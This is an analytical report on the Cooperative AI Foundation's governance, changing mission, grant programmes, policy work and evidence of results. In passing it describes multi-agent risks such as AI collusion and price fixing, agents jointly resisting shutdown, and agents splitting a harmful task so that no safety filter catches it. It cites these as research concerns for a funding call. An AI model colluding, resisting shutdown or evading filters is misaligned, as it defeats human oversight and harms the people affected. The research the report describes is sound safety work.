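Both sets of accounts report no related-party transactions, which are dealings between a charity and people or organisations close to it, such as trustees, their families and companies they control. Under the accounting definition, two organisations are not related parties merely because they share a director or because one depends on the other's money. This statement is therefore compatible with everything above, and it does not establish whether the board is independent in a broader sense.

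A board with no ties would probably be worse at its job. Few people know this field well, and many of them work at the large AI companies or at universities that apply for grants. Five of the eight people who wrote the 2020 paper now serve the Foundation: Dafoe and Graepel as trustees, and Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and Kate Larson as advisers. The Foundation also wants AI companies to use the research it funds, and trustees who work at one know whom to approach and what would be useful there.

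Academic funders face the same problem, since the best reviewers of a proposal are often the applicant's colleagues or competitors. They usually ask people with a conflict of interest to leave the room, and the Foundation may well do this too. It could reassure outsiders with very little effort by naming the members of its Grantmaking Committee and reporting each year how often they and the trustees had stepped aside.

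## How the mission and the grants have changed

The Foundation has spent most of its money on academic research, but since 2024 it has put much more effort into AI safety and policy. Its mission statement hints at this change. The original mission was only to "support research". In the 2023 accounts this became "research and practice", and the trustees added that they wanted decision-makers to understand the field and use its findings. Norman and Hammond repeated the phrase in the Foundation's 2024 strategy. They thought universities, governments and the companies building the most powerful AI paid too little attention to cooperative AI.

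They also wrote that the Foundation wanted to "control" cooperation between AI systems rather than "encourage" it, because some cooperation is undesirable. In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues had treated harm to outsiders, such as the customers of price-fixing sellers, as secondary, but by 2024 the Foundation described preventing it as part of its job.

The older wording, "support research", still appeared in the Foundation's charity register entry, as Open Charities copied it in May 2026, and in the Foundation's description of itself in *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* that June. Staff may have reused old text, so the grants are better evidence of what changed.

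### How the Foundation chooses what to fund

The Foundation judges possible projects by their importance, neglectedness and tractability, criteria common among funders in the effective altruism movement. Roughly, according to its mission page, a project is important if it would help make advanced AI more cooperative, neglected if nobody else is likely to do it, and tractable if researchers can make progress on it. The Foundation looks for improvements over the next 10 to 20 years or longer.

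Neglectedness is the criterion furthest from normal academic practice. Research groups often compete to solve the same famous problem, and solving it first is good for a career. The Foundation prefers to fund work on other problems, since somebody will solve the famous one even without its help.

The Foundation accepts that people could misuse cooperative skills. It recognizes that a system that understands others well can find deals that suit everyone but can also deceive and manipulate them, and that the ability to make binding agreements also makes it possible to make binding threats. The Foundation therefore aims for "differential progress", which means advancing skills that make people better off in a wide range of situations faster than "dual-use" skills, which are also useful for deceiving or overpowering others.

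This is more cautious than the view of Dafoe and colleagues, who hypothesised that large, widely shared gains in cooperative ability are good on balance. Even if they were wrong, a funder could do good by choosing the right projects, for instance by funding ways to detect secret collusion between AI systems before funding better negotiators.

But the Foundation's examples of dual-use skills are understanding and commitment, two of the four categories into which Dafoe and colleagues divided the field. Applied strictly, the principle would rule out a large part of cooperative AI. The principle also concerns only relative progress, so a project that helped honest bargaining a lot and extortion a little would pass, even though it made extortion easier. Once researchers publish a method, the Foundation cannot control who uses it.

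The Foundation has moved towards measuring dangerous skills rather than building them, which is a sensible way to apply the principle. For 2025 it gave priority to research on what AI systems can do, and tend to do, in situations that call for cooperation. It gave Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University 639,830 Swedish kronor, about £50,000, to develop ways of measuring how good AI systems are at coercion. Such tests still carry some risk, because a developer could train a system to score well on them.

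The Foundation also considers risk when it selects PhD fellows. According to *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, it asks whether the research could contribute to more dangerous systems and whether the applicant can reduce that danger. But its grant lists include only funded projects, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever rejected good research as too dangerous.

### Building an academic field, 2021 to 2023

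The Foundation made its first grants before it was ready to take any applications except small, urgent ones. In *Announcements*, it promised Conitzer's laboratory $500,000 in addition to the funder's own $3 million. The laboratory works on the decision theory and game theory that artificial agents would need in order to cooperate. The Foundation also paid for a postdoctoral researcher, Christian Schroeder de Witt, to join Jakob Foerster's new group at Oxford.

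The Foundation began making grants on a larger scale in 2023, when it awarded £1.81 million, about one and a half times its target. It gave £10,000 to Akbir Khan, a PhD student at University College London, and the rest to eight universities. The trustees wrote in that year's accounts that they had concentrated on academia to help build the foundations of the field.

Much of the research was quite basic, as the Foundation's list of grants shows:

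- At Stanford, which received the largest sum, Tobias Gerstenberg and Dorsa Sadigh would study how people judge whether one agent is helping or hindering another.
- At Cornell, Joseph Halpern would look for a useful definition of intention, including intentions that several agents share.
- At Bonn, Wolfram Barfuss would investigate when learning agents start to cooperate although nobody designed them to.
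- At MIT, Dylan Hadfield-Menell would run a contest in Melting Pot, a set of simulated worlds for testing how agents deal with unfamiliar partners. It drew 672 submissions from 117 teams.

Funding established professors was a reasonable way to start a field, because they bring students and credibility. It fits less well with a focus on neglected work, because professors at Stanford and Harvard can usually apply for money elsewhere. It is hard to know how much of this work would have happened without the grants.

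### The grant programme of 2024

In 2024 the Foundation opened its grants to almost any research within cooperative AI, with four deadlines over the year. It planned to commit up to £1.57 million. It received about 350 applications and funded three, worth £657,000 in total. One, at the University of Michigan, was for measuring the cooperativeness of competing AI agents. Another, at the University of Washington, was about how norms emerge among self-interested agents. The third, at Harvard, was for AI tools to help negotiators in humanitarian crises.

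Total grant spending that year was higher, at £1.03 million, because the Foundation also paid for fellowships and training. The breakdown comes from the 2024 accounts:

| Type of grant | Amount |
|---|---|
| Three research grants | £678,818 |
| PhD fellowships | £278,142 |
| Two external programmes for early-career researchers | £69,077 |
| Other | £2,201 |
| Total | £1,028,238 |

The figure for research grants is about £22,000 higher than the £657,000 the trustees report elsewhere in the same accounts. The difference is probably due to exchange rates, since the Foundation awarded all three grants in dollars.

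The new PhD fellowship attracted much stronger applications. The Foundation received 150, judged 30% of them relevant and high-quality, and chose 16 fellows. Eight received full funding and eight received other benefits.

In *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025* (2024), Cecilia Elena Tilli, then the Foundation's associate director for research and grants, explained why the research call had gone so badly by comparison. A large majority of the proposals were not about cooperative AI as the Foundation understood it, and many of the rest did not match its priorities. Tilli blamed the Foundation for communicating those priorities badly. It did not fund any proposal without conditions or revisions. Several applicants it had encouraged to try again never did, while others took any feedback as encouragement and resubmitted proposals that had no real chance.

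Staff and volunteer reviewers also spent so much time on weak proposals that other work suffered. The outside advisers who made the final recommendations had more pressing duties, and different people took part in each round, so nobody learned much from earlier decisions.

For 2025 the Foundation made several changes:

- Applicants had to choose from a list of specific research areas.
- They first sent a short outline, and only the best could submit a full proposal, with a chance to revise it in response to reviewers.
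- Early-career researchers could apply for up to £100,000 for a project of up to a year.
- Staff took over the final recommendations from the advisers, who could still comment and disagree.
- There would be two rounds a year instead of four, and far fewer unsuccessful applicants would get feedback.

Tilli accepted that quicker decisions would mean losing some good proposals, but thought exceptional ones would be easy to spot. That seems right for proposals that look exceptional from the start, but a two-page outline of an unusual idea by an unknown researcher is harder to judge.

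The changes led to eight more grants by July 2025, four of which the Foundation described in a new list of grants (2025). These four were much smaller, together costing roughly as much as the Michigan grant. However, according to *Research Grants 2025*, the Foundation closed the 2025 call after the first deadline, so the planned second round does not seem to have taken place.

One of the new grants involved a conflict of interest. The Foundation gave £74,344 to the Center on Long-Term Risk to study how AI systems might acquire unintended goals such as spite. Clifton, a trustee of both organisations, had joined the Foundation's board about six weeks before it published the grant. Applications had closed in January, so the other trustees may well have approved it before Clifton arrived. The project is about cooperation and is easy to defend on its merits, but the Foundation should have said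 when it made the decision and who took part.

For 2027, the Foundation's PhD fellowship will no longer cover tuition or living costs. Fellows will get $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, $600 for wellbeing and productivity, and small equipment grants. The Foundation gives no reason for the change. It may be saving money because the funder's current commitment is ending, or it may want to reach more students who already have a salary.

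### From research towards safety and policy

The Foundation's contests reflect a change in the field. Melting Pot tested agents that learn by trial and error in simulated worlds. A year later, the Concordia contest tested agents built on language models, in text-based worlds that resemble tabletop role-playing games. It drew 878 submissions from 197 participants, and 15 did better than the best of the baseline agents used for comparison. The main goal was to build a community of researchers. These numbers suggest that the Foundation succeeded in attracting people, but they are weaker evidence of progress in making agents cooperate.

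Policy work became a regular activity in 2024, though the Foundation had already advised on preparations for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. In the consultation on the EU Code of Practice, it submitted a short version of a draft report on multi-agent risks and gained a place in the working groups on identifying and reducing risks. The Foundation says most of its additions survived in later drafts, but this does not show how much they influenced the final Code.

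The full report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* by Hammond, Chan and colleagues, came out in February 2025. It argues that making each AI system safe will not make a group of them safe. Two systems may each serve their owners faithfully and still end up in conflict because the owners want different things. Small errors can add up across a network, and systems that are harmless on their own may be able to do something dangerous together.

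The 44 authors include Hadfield and Clifton. They distinguish three ways in which groups of agents can fail:

- Miscoordination: agents with the same goal fail to work together, like two drivers who both want to avoid a crash and swerve the same way.
- Conflict: agents with different goals fail to cooperate, for example in a military crisis.
- Collusion: agents cooperate where people want them to compete, for example by fixing prices.

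They then describe seven factors that make such failures more likely:

- Information asymmetries: some agents know things that others do not.
- Network effects: a small change in one part of a network can transform the behaviour of the whole.
- Selection pressures: training and competition can reward bad behaviour.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that keep reacting to each other can create feedback loops.
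- Commitment and trust: agents may be unable to make believable promises, or may use commitments to threaten.
- Emergent agency: a group may develop goals or abilities that none of its members has.
- Multi-agent security: attackers can exploit weaknesses that exist only when agents interact.

Most of these dynamics were still forecasts when Hammond announced the report in *New Report* (2025). The report's way of organising the subject has caught on, though. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks from AI, uses the same three failures and seven factors in its category for multi-agent risks.

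### The $10 million call and other work in 2026

The report was also one of three papers that informed the June 2026 funding call. The Foundation joined Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and ARIA in the call, with support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. The call offers up to $10 million, well over twice what the Foundation spent on grants from mid-2022 to the end of 2024. Researchers could apply for up to $300,000 for exploratory projects or up to $1 million for more ambitious ones.

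Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* sets out four areas of research: realistic environments for testing groups of agents, how those groups behave, systems that let agents identify and trust each other, and methods for overseeing them. Its examples include agents that jointly resist being switched off, and agents that split up a harmful task so that no single agent's safety filter catches it. The agenda also includes work on better ways for agents to make believable commitments, particularly ones that carry less risk of misuse, which applies differential progress to the Foundation's own example of threats.

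The partners have not published how much each is paying. According to the Foundation's page on the call, one or more of them will fund each successful project and may add conditions. Schmidt Sciences handles the applications. The Foundation's income was only about $3 million in 2024, so it is probably contributing a fairly small share. In *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), Google DeepMind expected the partners to announce the winners in autumn 2026, but they do not seem to have named any by early December.

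The call excludes lobbying and research that advocates particular laws. The Foundation does its policy work separately. In September 2026 it published a memo on governing multi-agent AI, which came out of a workshop in Paris with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. As Marta Bieńkiewicz, the Foundation's policy and partnerships manager, explained in *New Memo* (2026), the memo recommends action in five areas:

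- identifying agents, for instance with standard IDs
- testing how they behave together
- monitoring them continuously
- reporting incidents early
- using liability, insurance and procurement rules to reward good behaviour

The Foundation's blog covered a similar range that summer, with posts on recent multi-agent safety incidents, AI for democracy, and AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf.

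### Aim or emphasis

Most of these changes look like changes of emphasis. The original mission page was already about advanced AI and improvements over decades, and it warned about deception and threats. It also listed workshops, student support and prizes among the ways to support research. The charitable objects have included safe regulation since 2022. In 2026, Hammond was still teaching people to weigh importance against misuse, according to *'Cooperative AI Summer School 2026' Event Recap*.

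The biggest addition to the Foundation's work is its attempt to influence rules directly. Its 2021 plans covered grants, events and research, but not advising governments. The Foundation also does more of its own work. Grants fell from 77% of its spending in 2023 to 59% in 2024, partly because it found few proposals to fund and partly because it hired staff and ran more events.

In 2021 researchers mostly studied groups of AI agents in simulations, but by 2026 companies were deploying them. That change would have given the Foundation good reason to spend more time on safety and policy even if its aims had stayed the same.

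### Evidence of results

The Foundation published its first impact report in March 2025, covering its work up to the end of 2024. Tilli wrote in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (2025) that the report was mainly about activities and the reasons for expecting them to help, because many of the research projects were still running. The report can show that the Foundation did what it planned and how participants felt about the activities. Of those at the 2024 summer school, 74% said it had increased their motivation to work on cooperative AI, and most people at the retreat for senior researchers said it had led to new collaborations.

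These results are encouraging but weak. People who apply to a summer school on cooperative AI are already interested in it, and those who have just enjoyed a free course may rate it generously. Motivation is also only an indirect measure of progress towards safer AI. Above all, the surveys do not show what would have happened without the Foundation, which is its own question about neglectedness.

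The Foundation's summer school had about 50 participants in 2023, 46 in 2024, over 65 in 2025 and 45 in 2026. These figures are a poor measure of demand because they also depend on how many places the Foundation offered.

The first PhD fellowship round offers a better test. The Foundation rated about 45 applications highly but chose only 16 fellows, so it turned down nearly 30 promising applicants. In a few years it could check how many people in each group still work on cooperative AI and what they have achieved. The fellows were presumably somewhat stronger already, so the comparison would slightly overstate the fellowship's effect, but it would be much more informative than asking people whether they enjoyed the course.
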